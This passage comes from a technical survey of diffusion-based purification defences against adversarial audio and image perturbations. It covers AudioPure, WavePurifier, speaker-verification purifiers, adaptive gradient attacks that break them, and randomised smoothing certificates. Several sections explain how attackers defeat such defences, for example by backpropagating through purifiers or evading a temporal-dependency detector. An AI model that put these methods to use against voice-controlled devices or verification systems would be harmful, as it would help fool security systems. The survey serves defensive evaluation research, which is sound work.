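Even identical distributions would not guarantee correct answers. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that an attacker could make every "yes" sound like a natural "no" and vice versa. The clean and adversarial distributions would be the same before any noise was added, with a divergence of zero, yet the recogniser would get every word wrong. The theorem also covers only the forward process, so it does not show whether a trained network will turn the noisy recording back into the right words.

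Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *WavePurifier* that if an individual clean clip and its adversarial version receive the same noise, the difference between them shrinks from δ to √ᾱₙ · δ after n steps, approaching zero as n grows. But the speech shrinks by the same factor, so the perturbation is as loud relative to the speech as before. With DiffWave's schedule, three steps shrink both by only 0.03%. Bai and colleagues tested the shrinking without the noise on a speaker verification system under attack. The EER stayed at 69.35%, the same as with no defence, so any protection from the forward process must come from the noise.

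### AudioPure on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on recordings of the digits zero to nine from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips. By default, AudioPure purifies the waveform in three steps. The system then computes a mel spectrogram, and ResNeXt, an image-style network, classifies it as one of the ten digits. Neither DiffWave nor the classifier needs retraining. DiffPure's formulas left audible noise in the output when applied to DiffWave, so Wu and colleagues adjusted them to match the noise schedule used to train DiffWave.

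#### The adaptive attack

Wu and colleagues' main attacker knows the purifier and computes gradients through all of it. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every reverse step, which can exhaust a graphics card's memory. Wu and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a differential equation and solves a second equation for the gradient, recomputing the intermediate states as it goes. They describe the resulting gradients as accurate, but with only a few coarse steps, the recomputed states can differ from the original ones, which would weaken the attack.

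The attack is PGD, with the perturbation limited to a maximum norm of 0.002 (about 66 in 16-bit units) or an L2 norm of 0.253. Changing every sample by 0.002 gives a perturbation with this L2 norm, so the L2 attacker has the same energy but can concentrate it where it does most damage. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, and also includes the black-box attack FAKEBOB.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | L2 PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
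|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Median smoothing | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Down-sampling | 99 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Band-pass filter | 99 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The simple transformations gave almost no protection. Only adversarial training, which used ten-step PGD examples with the same maximum norm, was comparable to AudioPure. It did better than AudioPure against FAKEBOB and on clean digits, but was 13 to 19 percentage points worse against the long white-box attacks. AudioPure's results hardly depended on whether the attacker limited the maximum norm or the L2 norm, which is an advantage of not training on any particular attack.

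Wu and colleagues checked for two common weaknesses in such tests: too few gradient steps and too few random runs for EOT. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps, and using more EOT runs made little difference. Under a 70-step attack, AudioPure kept accuracy between 79% and 85% with four spectrogram classifiers, and at 70% with one waveform classifier.

They also compared AudioPure with other defences that use a separate network. With a denoiser trained on stored adversarial digits, accuracy fell from 98% on clean digits to 1% under the 70-step attack. Fine-tuning the denoiser against attacks on the whole system raised accuracy under attack to 41% but lowered clean accuracy to 90%. A speech version of Defense-GAN scored 0% under attack and only 8% on clean digits, which is worse than guessing. Its generator evidently couldn't reproduce speech, so this result doesn't show how well a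 working version would resist attacks.

#### Choosing the number of steps

The next table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly under a ten-step attack, for different numbers of diffusion steps and different maximum norms of the perturbation.

| Maximum norm | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
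| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

The best number of steps rises from one to five as the perturbation gets louder. At each of these settings, the noise's standard deviation is about 2.4 to 5 times the perturbation's limit. A defender who knew the limit could use this range as a rule of thumb, but in practice the attacker chooses the perturbation after the defender has chosen the noise. One step works best against the quietest attack but fails completely against one eight times as large.

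With ten steps, accuracy was between 63% and 68% whatever the size of the perturbation. The added noise probably caused most of the errors by erasing the digit. Five steps were too few for very loud perturbations. Accuracy was 42% at a norm of 0.03, where the distortion is obvious, and zero at 0.05.

These figures somewhat overstate the defence's robustness because the attack took only ten gradient steps. At the default setting, a longer attack lowered accuracy from 89% to 84%.

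#### Waveforms or spectrograms?

A diffusion model for images can also purify the mel spectrogram after the system has computed it. Wu and colleagues trained one on spectrograms of the same digits and attacked it in the same way. It was more accurate than the waveform model on clean digits (99% compared with 97%) and under the ten-step attack limited by maximum norm (92% compared with 89%). The ten-step attack alone would have made it look like the stronger defence, but its accuracy fell to 71% at 100 steps and to 49% under the L2 attack, compared with 84% for the waveform model in both cases.

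Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram model does worse because a spectrogram contains less information than a waveform. It could also do worse because the two models have different architectures, or because the same schedule does not add comparable noise to a waveform and a spectrogram.

In *DualPure*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) purify spoken commands for self-driving cars by first disrupting the perturbation in the waveform and then running a diffusion model on the spectrogram. They describe the method as fast enough for real time and report improvements of about 6.3% against white-box attacks and 1.08% against black-box ones. The order makes sense given Wu and colleagues' results, since an attacker must get through the waveform stage before the weaker spectrogram stage. A spectrogram is also much smaller than a waveform, so diffusion takes less computation. Whether the combination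 resists long attacks better than AudioPure depends on how accurately the attacker's gradients pass through both stages.

#### Speed

On an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, classifying a one-second clip took 0.10 seconds without AudioPure and 1.02 seconds with three steps. Each extra step added about a quarter of a second. A user would notice a one-second delay after every command, and many voice-controlled devices have much weaker processors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the slowdown as a limitation and suggest faster sampling methods.

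### From ten digits to whole sentences

Digits are an easy case for a purifier because the classifier chooses between only ten words, and can often recognise "six" even if noise has destroyed one of its consonants. A speech recogniser has to distinguish thousands of words, many of which differ by a single faint sound. It also has more chances to make a mistake, because it transcribes whole sentences. If it got each word of purified audio right with AudioPure's clean accuracy of 97%, and errors were independent, it would transcribe 74% of ten-word sentences perfectly. At AudioPure's 84% accuracy under attack, it would transcribe only 17% perfectly.

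Results on another set of commands suggest that the digits were unusually favourable. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on recordings of four keywords, lasting between 0.48 and 1.92 seconds. Two-step purification lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 91%. Accuracy under a ten-step attack was 61%, compared with 90% for digits, even though a system with four answers should be easier to protect than one with ten.

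In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested AudioPure's purifier on full sentences. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make DeepSpeech transcribe 900 Common Voice recordings as one of three commands, depending on the recording's length. The table gives results for the 300 recordings lasting three to four seconds, whose target was "switch off internet connection". Character error rates (CERs) are measured against the true transcript.

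| Steps | Exact target phrase | CER, clean | CER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 24.3% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 49.0% | 54.0% |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two steps completely defend against the attack. This is true in that DeepSpeech never returned the attacker's exact phrase, but most of the speaker's words were lost too. Even at four steps, the best setting for attacked recordings, more than half of the characters were wrong, and the error rate on clean speech had tripled. As with MP3 compression and WaveGuard's transformations, blocking the attacker's phrase was much easier than recovering the speaker's words. The attack also wasn't designed to evade the purifier, so its zero success rates are evidence only about attackers who don't know the purifier is there.

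The choice of diffusion model may explain some of the damage. Both groups used the public DiffWave model, which appears to have learned from one-second clips of spoken digits, so it had little chance to learn how sentences sound. DeepSpeech is also an old recogniser that performs poorly on noisy audio. More recently, Bai and colleagues purified 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings with one step of AudioPure and transcribed them with a large version of Whisper. The WER was 3.20%, compared with 3.88% without purification, so one step did no measurable harm. Purification may therefore be more practical with modern recognisers, but this test did not include attacks on Whisper.

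Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector, in the same way as WaveGuard. They flagged a recording if two steps of purification changed its transcript by a CER of more than 0.57. This caught 94% to 98% of the attacked sentences, but the purifier damages clean transcripts too much to make a good detector. It flagged 19% to 24% of clean sentences, while WaveGuard's best transformations had flagged none of 100 clean clips.

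Detection is slow for a defence with this error rate. On an RTX 3060, it took 2.2 seconds for a sentence lasting one to two seconds and 8.4 seconds for one lasting six to seven seconds.

#### Different noise for different frequencies

WavePurifier addresses long commands with a hierarchical design, in which some frequency bands of the spectrogram receive more noise than others. This could help because speech has much less energy at high frequencies, so an amount of noise that leaves a vowel intact can erase an "s". The procedure is as follows:

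1. Compute the recording's spectrogram and set the phases aside.
2. Cut the spectrogram into square pieces, since public image models accept only squares.
3. Purify each piece with a diffusion model fine-tuned on clean speech, using a different number of steps for each frequency band.
4. Join the pieces, restore the original phases and convert the result back into a waveform.
5. Apply a further denoiser to remove leftover noise.

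Guo and colleagues show why a single large amount of noise is risky. In their example, the shape of the speech was still recognisable after 200 steps but not after 400. Starting from step 400, the model generated a plausible spectrogram with high-frequency energy that the original did not contain. The model had started to invent speech. (Step counts are not comparable with AudioPure's, because the models and noise schedules differ.)

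They made 300 adversarial examples with three attacks and tried 140 settings on each attack. With the same settings for all attacks, they report lower character and word error rates than seven other defences. They also tested four commercial transcription services. *WAVEPURIFIER*, the project's demo page, lists WaveGuard's transformations among the competitors, but not at the settings that Hussain and colleagues chose. It lists down-sampling to 2 kHz instead of 6 kHz. If 2 kHz is the sampling rate, the audio would contain nothing above 1,000 Hz, and no recogniser could be expected to recover the sentence.

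The fourth step is probably the weakest part of the design, because the attacker's phases bypass the diffusion model, as they bypass the generator in the class-conditional version of Defense-GAN.

Guo and colleagues' threat model does not include an attacker who optimises against the purifier. They assume that the attacker targets recognisers such as DeepSpeech and Lingvo and has limited computation for each example, arguing that computationally intensive attacks are impractical. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject this kind of assumption. An attacker who wants to play one command through many devices has to compute the perturbation only once.

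### Speaker verification: sound quality or protection

Researchers also use diffusion purification well outside speech recognition. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies it to deepfake detectors, and *De-AntiFake* (2025) applies it to recordings protected against voice cloning. Researchers have tested the most variants on speaker verification, where a purifier must preserve the details of a voice.

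The first was diffusion-based adversarial purification (DAP). In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) trained a DiffWave model on adversarial examples and gave it the recording's spectrogram as an additional input, which helps it reconstruct the original voice. They compared DAP against added noise on 1,000 trials, and the table gives the EER.

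| Defence | No attack | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| DAP, 1,000 training steps | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| DAP, 80,000 training steps | 1.3% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

With short training, DAP was barely better than plain noise. Longer training halved its errors on genuine recordings but doubled its errors under PGD. A model that reconstructs voices more faithfully may also reconstruct more of the perturbation, as Defense-GAN did when its search ran too long.

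DAP's main advantage was sound quality. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, recordings scored 3.12 after purification, compared with 1.56 after noise was added. Five listeners judged 50 purified recordings and heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%. None of the attackers in this test knew about DAP.

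DAP gave poor protection in a 2026 comparison on the same verification network, for which Bai, Zhang, Li and five others retrained it. Under a 50-step L2 attack, the EER was 21.9% with DAP and 3.6% with AudioPure, although the attack again did not account for either purifier. According to the 2023 paper, DAP adds noise before denoising, but according to the 2026 paper, it applies the reverse process directly to the received recording. If the later description is right, no added noise masks the perturbation before denoising, which would explain both the good sound quality and the weak protection.

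In *Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the sound further by conditioning the model on text as well as audio, so that it has less to infer from the noisy signal. Another successor saves time by running the diffusion on mel spectrograms and rebuilding the waveform with a vocoder, but Bai and colleagues report that the vocoder reduces the sound quality.

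### Is the denoising necessary?

DAP only narrowly beat plain noise, so it is unclear how much denoising adds. Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure with and without its reverse (denoising) process, under a 50-step MI-FGSM attack that ignored the purifier. The EER was 69.4% without a defence. With one diffusion step, AudioPure reduced it to 3.9%, and the noise alone reduced it to 4.1%. With three steps, the noise alone did better, at 6.0% against 7.0%. Leaving out the reverse process also made the one-step version about 11 times as fast. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise.

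The denoiser in this test removed hardly any noise, however. Attacked recordings scored 1.442 on PESQ after AudioPure and 1.437 after plain noise of 0.01, the amount that the first diffusion step adds. One reason could be that the model appears to have been trained on spoken digits, while the recordings were YouTube interviews. Another could be that the reverse process adds fresh noise. By Wu and colleagues' definitions, its last step adds noise of 0.01, as much as a one-step purifier adds at the start. A better denoiser could behave differently.

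Another way to improve on a fixed amount of noise is to set the amount for each recording. Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI), from 2025, uses the diffusion model to estimate how far an input lies from natural data and adds more noise to inputs that are farther away. In principle, clean recordings would then be altered less. But when Bai and colleagues added SSNI to AudioPure, results were no better on genuine recordings and slightly worse on attacked ones, and processing a recording took longer than playing it.

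#### Learning which noise to add

Bai and colleagues' own method, the positive-incentive noise predictor (PnP), replaces some of the random noise with noise that a network computes for each recording. The added noise is

λ · predicted noise + √(1 − λ²) · random noise

with λ = 0.7, which gives the two parts nearly equal weight. Training makes the verification system's score for the original recording high against two others, the same recording after PnP and an adversarial version after PnP. The name refers to noise that makes a task easier instead of harder.

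The main version, PnP-Diff, adds noise in the same proportions as a diffusion model's forward process. It doesn't need a denoiser, but Bai and colleagues also tested it with a denoiser trained to remove PnP's noise. A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, adds noise without that schedule. All attacks in the table are 50-step MI-FGSM with a maximum norm of 30 in 16-bit units. The adaptive attacker computes gradients through the purifier. Processing time includes verification and is a percentage of the recording's duration, measured on a data-centre graphics card.

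| Purifier | EER, no attack | EER, attacker unaware | EER, adaptive attack | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| Noise of 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 0.6% |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | – | 7.2% |
| AudioPure, 1 step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 5.0% |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95% | 4.05% | – | 108.5% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.4% |
| PnP-Diff, 1 step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 1.4% |
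| PnP-Diff, 2 steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 1.4% |
| PnP-Diff with trained denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% | 1.7% |

PnP-Diff protects about as well as AudioPure, does less harm to genuine recordings and takes under a third of the time. Unlike AudioPure, it needs adversarial examples for training. Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks against one verification network, but it also worked well on three others, keeping the EER at 2.9% or lower under attacks made for each.

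Plain noise and AudioPure worked equally well against attackers unaware of the defence, but the adaptive attack raised the EER to 41.6% with plain noise and only 10.4% with AudioPure. Denoising therefore seems to matter a great deal once the attacker knows about the defence, even if it hardly changes the sound.

That conclusion is less certain because the EER was only 2.4% when Bai and colleagues removed the noise and tested the same adaptive examples on the undefended verification system. A perturbation that survives random noise should normally work without noise as well. The attack and the test may have used the same noise values, so that the perturbation worked only with those values. Plain noise would then be a stronger defence than the 41.6% figure suggests. The adaptive attack may also have been too weak against AudioPure and PnP, because Bai and colleagues do not mention using EOT.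 Drawing fresh noise for each test and using EOT in the attack would settle both points.

The trained denoiser makes purified recordings sound much better. It raised the PESQ score of attacked recordings from 1.61 with PnP-Diff alone to 3.59, close to the 3.78 they had before purification. But it nearly doubled the EER under adaptive attack, from 11.15% to 20.60%, probably because it also restored some of the attacker's changes.

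## Informed attacks on generative purifiers, and what can be guaranteed

In speaker verification, AudioPure and plain noise protected about equally well until the attacker computed gradients through the purifier. Such an attack needs good gradients, which are hard to obtain through a generative purifier, so a weak defence can look strong. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for diffusion purifiers on images, where accuracy under better attacks is much lower than originally reported.

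### Why the gradient goes wrong

To differentiate through a latent search such as Defense-GAN's, an attacker has to unroll it, treating all 200 steps as one very deep network. If each step typically multiplies the gradient by 0.95, the gradient shrinks to about 0.000035 of its original size over the 200 steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.05, it grows about 17,000-fold. Either way, the gradient may be useless to the attacker.

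An attacker can avoid unrolling by considering only where the search ends. Suppose that it has converged on a latent vector z*, and that J is the matrix of the generator's derivatives there. If the output is close to the input, a small change dx in the input changes the output by approximately

dG = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ dx

This is the projection from the linear example for Defense-GAN, applied to the tangent plane of the generator's range at G(z*). It requires derivatives at only one point, but Defense-GAN deliberately stops its search early, possibly before it converges. The successful attacks on the original Defense-GAN instead used BPDA or searched the generator's range directly.

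Diffusion purifiers have the same problem with depth. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, and Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, put the total at thousands of layers. Memory is also an obstacle, as ordinary backpropagation could not handle 30 steps in their test on a professional graphics card.

BPDA and the adjoint method both avoid these problems, but BPDA's gradient is only approximate, and the adjoint method depends on the accuracy of its numerical solver. Two methods from 2023 instead backpropagate through the denoising itself:

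- A surrogate chain removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, introduced this method.
- Segment-wise backpropagation, from Kang and colleagues, stores only the image at each step. It then works backwards, rebuilding the network's intermediate results for one step at a time. Memory use stays almost constant even for 1,000 steps.

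BPDA works best when the purifier changes its input little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines how image purifiers change clean inputs. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity function, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so BPDA's gradient doesn't match what they do. BPDA probably failed against WaveGuard's LPC transformation and the vocoder for the same reason.

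#### Noise in the gradient

Against a randomised purifier, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several runs. If the runs are independent, the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 16 runs cuts the noise to a quarter of that in a single run.

PGD with a maximum norm uses only the sign of the gradient to decide whether to move each sample up or down. Suppose the true gradient for one sample is 1 and the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 4. A single run then gives the right sign 60% of the time. Averaging 16 runs gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 256 runs gives it almost always. Halving the noise takes four times as much computation.

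If BPDA or the adjoint method gives a gradient that points in the wrong direction on average, averaging over more runs only estimates that wrong direction more precisely. Accuracy can then stop falling long before the attack is close to optimal. Designers often add runs and gradient steps until accuracy stops falling, and take this as a sign that the attack is close to optimal, but it is not reliable evidence when the gradient may be systematically wrong.

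### Revised results for image purifiers

The usual test for image purifiers uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Lee and Kim attacked several purifiers with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 runs at each step. They backpropagated through the whole defence when memory allowed and through a surrogate chain otherwise. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy under earlier gradient methods. ADP and GDMP are purifiers similar to DiffPure, while DISCO predicts clean pixel values with a non-diffusion network.

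| Purifier | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

The surrogate chain is also an approximation, so the DiffPure result does not isolate the adjoint method's error. SODEF, a defence based on a differential equation but not on diffusion, allows a cleaner comparison because Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all of it. Without SODEF, the classifier was 53.7% accurate under attack. With SODEF, it was 57.8% accurate when the attacker used the adjoint method, but only 49.3% accurate when the attacker used the full gradient. SODEF therefore made the classifier slightly less robust, which the adjoint method's error had hidden.

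The choice of attack also mattered. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites this figure as an example of overestimated robustness. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with their better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was still 63.6%, compared with 46.8% under PGD with EOT.

Part of the difficulty is deciding when an attack on a randomised defence has succeeded. If the classifier labels a purified image correctly in 90% of runs, it will mislabel it by chance in one run in ten. An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the image almost as well protected as before. Kang and colleagues therefore keep optimising every image, including those already mislabelled.

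They also give the attack a second goal, which does not depend on a gradient from the far end of the chain. In addition to the classification loss, it maximises

E[α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

where xₜ is the noisy image at step t on the way into the noise, x′ₜ is the image at the same step on the way out, d is the distance between them and α(t) is a weight. Pushing the two apart disrupts the denoising at intermediate steps, where the chain back to the input is shorter. Applying this loss at steps spread evenly over the chain worked better than applying it only near the beginning or the end.

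With the smaller of two classifiers, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, almost exactly Lee and Kim's figure. With the larger classifier, the original figure was 71.29%, but Lee and Kim measured 51.13%, Kang and colleagues 45.31%, and *ADBM* (2024), using another attack, 45.83%. The agreement suggests that further improvements to the attacks may bring smaller gains with this kind of perturbation, although each figure is still only an upper limit on DiffPure's accuracy under attack.

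#### Purification compared with adversarial training

The lower figures also put DiffPure behind adversarial training. Its original 70.64% was higher than the score of the best adversarially trained network of the same size in Lee and Kim's comparison, which was 66.0% under PGD. Its revised figure is about 19 percentage points below that network's score. Lee and Kim's own improved purifier, which purifies each image eight times, reached only 55.8%. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, their purifier scored 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network.

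Putting a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and using more noise in the purifier lowered it further to 53.0%. A plausible reason is that the network had learned to resist small perturbations, but the purified images contained errors of a different kind.

#### Staying close to the input

GDMP guides its denoising to keep the output similar to the input image. This preserves more of the image, but it can also preserve the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance, with guidance based on pixel differences, and with guidance based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

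| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The version of the purifier with the highest accuracy on clean images had almost no robustness to the better attack. Under BPDA, guidance had seemed to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

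The speech purifier DAP also uses its input as guidance, in the form of the attacked recording's spectrogram. The image results suggest that this guidance could help an informed attacker, but Bai and colleagues did not include DAP in their adaptive test.

#### Perturbations without a pixel limit

The attacks described so far limit how much each pixel can change. *TARO* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, 2025), which uses smooth, low-frequency changes and a measure of perceived similarity instead of a fixed norm. These changes resemble natural variation in images, so a diffusion model is less likely to remove them. In *TARO*'s test on 64 images, repeated three times, DiffBreak reduced accuracy to 0% with both DiffPure and a one-step denoiser. Accuracy was much higher with *TARO*'s own purifier in the same test.

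This is consistent with the figures of around 46%, because the attacker had more freedom. But real attackers care whether people notice a change, not whether it satisfies a particular norm.

An equivalent attack on speech seems possible. Speech is usually loudest at fairly low frequencies and can mask a louder perturbation there, while AudioPure's noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A perturbation shaped like the speech spectrum could therefore be louder relative to the noise without being easier to hear. Qin and colleagues' masking method already shapes perturbations in roughly this way, so testing the attack would mainly require combining their method with gradients through the purifier.

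#### The cost of a proper test

Weak tests persist partly because stronger ones take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that trains a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier and uses that network's gradient. The experiment took about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time, much of it spent generating training examples. A second attack, on a weaker purifier with only nine steps, used the full gradient and succeeded after about 96 hours of card time.

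Even then, the result was harder to interpret than for an ordinary classifier, because the purifier sometimes caused errors on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before purification. A fair test therefore also has to purify the clean images several times, to separate errors caused by the attack from those caused by the purifier.

### Adaptive attacks on audio defences

The audio defence that outside researchers have most clearly defeated is Yang and colleagues' temporal-dependency detector, and the attack required no difficult gradient computation. The detector transcribes the opening part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In ordinary speech, the two should nearly agree, because the first half of a sentence sounds the same whether or not the second half follows. An adversarial perturbation may depend on the whole recording, so cutting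 the recording short can change the transcript of what remains.

Yang and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the detector. According to Hussain and colleagues, the strongest adaptive test in Yang's work varied the fraction of the recording that the defender transcribed, and the attacker optimised for either the same fraction or a different one. A perturbation that works when the recording stops halfway may well fail when it stops after a third, so a defender who picks the fraction at random has an advantage over this attacker.

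Tramèr and colleagues removed that advantage by including several fractions in the attacker's loss. In outline, the attacker minimises

ℓ(x + δ, y) + Σₖ ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, yₖ)

where ℓ is the CTC loss, (x + δ)ₖ is the first fraction k of the recording, and yₖ is the part of the target phrase that should appear in it. Cutting off the end of a recording is easy to differentiate through, so the attacker needs no approximation. The attack fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation. The original test had failed because its attacker pursued too narrow a goal, a mistake that accurate gradients would not have corrected.

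#### AudioPure

The evidence on AudioPure is less conclusive. Wu and colleagues' white-box attack, which left 84% of spoken digits correctly classified, used the adjoint method, as did DiffPure's original evaluation. Their checks with more gradient steps and EOT runs cannot detect a systematic error in the gradient. The image results do not show how large such an error would be in AudioPure, because it has only three denoising steps and errors have less opportunity to accumulate than in DiffPure.

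The short chain also makes a better test practical. Its three diffusion steps should fit in the memory of a research graphics card, which would let an attacker backpropagate through all of them directly, as Lee and Kim advise. With 200 gradient steps and 20 runs of the purifier per gradient step, each clip would need 12,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network. Judging by Wu and colleagues' reported running times, this would take roughly three hours per clip on a desktop card, and less if the runs were processed together. Kang and colleagues found that short chains were more vulnerable, because their gradients are easier to compute.

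Bai and colleagues independently tested AudioPure in speaker verification with an adaptive attack, which raised the EER to only 10.40%, but the attack may have been too weak to be a good test. On the undefended system, the same adversarial recordings gave an EER of 8.60%, compared with 69.35% for an ordinary attack with the same number of steps and maximum norm. The adaptive attack therefore had little effect with or without AudioPure, although a perturbation designed to survive a purifier may lose some of its effect when the purifier is removed.

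#### SpeakerGuard

SpeakerGuard, a 2022 comparison by Guangke Chen and colleagues, tested many transformations for speaker recognition against adaptive attacks. Most did not reliably add protection when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Combining adversarial training with a transformation of the acoustic features gave the best result and did better than adversarial training alone. Lee and Kim found the opposite for diffusion purifiers on images, so whether the two approaches work well together may depend on how far the transformation moves ordinary inputs from what the classifier learned.

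### Randomised smoothing

However many attacks a defence survives, a better one may still defeat it. Randomised smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, offers a proof instead. It covers one recording at a time and every perturbation up to a certain L2 norm:

1. Make many copies of the recording and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy.
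3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose that the most common answer has a probability p of more than one half under this noise. No perturbation with an L2 norm below the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then change which answer is most common. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a Gaussian distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

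The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. If a fraction p of the noisy copies fall on the right side of a flat boundary, the recording itself must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from it. An attacker who moves the recording straight towards the boundary by a distance ‖δ‖ reduces the fraction to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals R. For a boundary of any other shape, the attacker needs to move at least as far. The proof does not depend on the attacker's gradients, knowledge or computing power.

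#### What a radius covers

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second perturbation that shifts every sample by 0.002 has an L2 norm of 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.25, so the certificate covers it. Over five seconds, the same shift is no louder, but its norm is 0.57, which the certificate does not cover.

Covering the five-second perturbation with the same noise would require p to be at least 98.8%. Long recordings are therefore harder to certify, and they also contain more words that could be transcribed incorrectly.

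#### AudioPure's certificates

Most classifiers perform badly on very noisy recordings, so p is often too low for a useful radius. The proof holds whatever happens after the noise is in place, which means that a defender can insert a denoiser before the classifier. Wu and colleagues used AudioPure's diffusion model for this. They chose the diffusion step with the matching amount of noise and estimated the clean recording in a single pass:

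x₀ = (xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε(xₙ, n)) / √ᾱₙ

They then classified 100,000 noisy copies of each clip. The next table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of clips for which the vote is correct and the certificate covers the stated radius. The second system is a classifier trained on recordings with the same amount of noise.

| System | σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
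| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noise | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Trained on noise | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| AudioPure | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

AudioPure's advantage is small at short radii and larger at long ones. But its best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 is only 40%, and that radius is slightly smaller than the 0.253 that Wu and colleagues allowed in their L2 attacks.

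The noise explains the low figures. If speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, noise of 0.5 is 14 dB louder, so most of what the classifier receives is the diffusion model's estimate. Even with no attack (a radius of 0), the classifier gets only 45% of the digits right, compared with 97% at AudioPure's normal three-step setting.

That normal setting cannot provide a useful certificate, because its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0245. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.99993. The radius would then be 3.8σ, or 0.093, much less than 0.253. The 84% accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit for a system with little noise, while the 40% certified accuracy is a guarantee for a different system with far more noise.

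An intermediate noise level might give a better result. With σ = 0.1, for instance, covering a radius of 0.25 requires a p of 99.4%, and many digits may reach that if the denoiser works well. Wu and colleagues report only the two higher levels.

The appendix also treats σ as the noise variance rather than the standard deviation. If the experiment did the same, a σ of 0.5 meant a standard deviation of about 0.71. Using 0.5 in the formula would then understate the certified radius, so the certificates would still hold.

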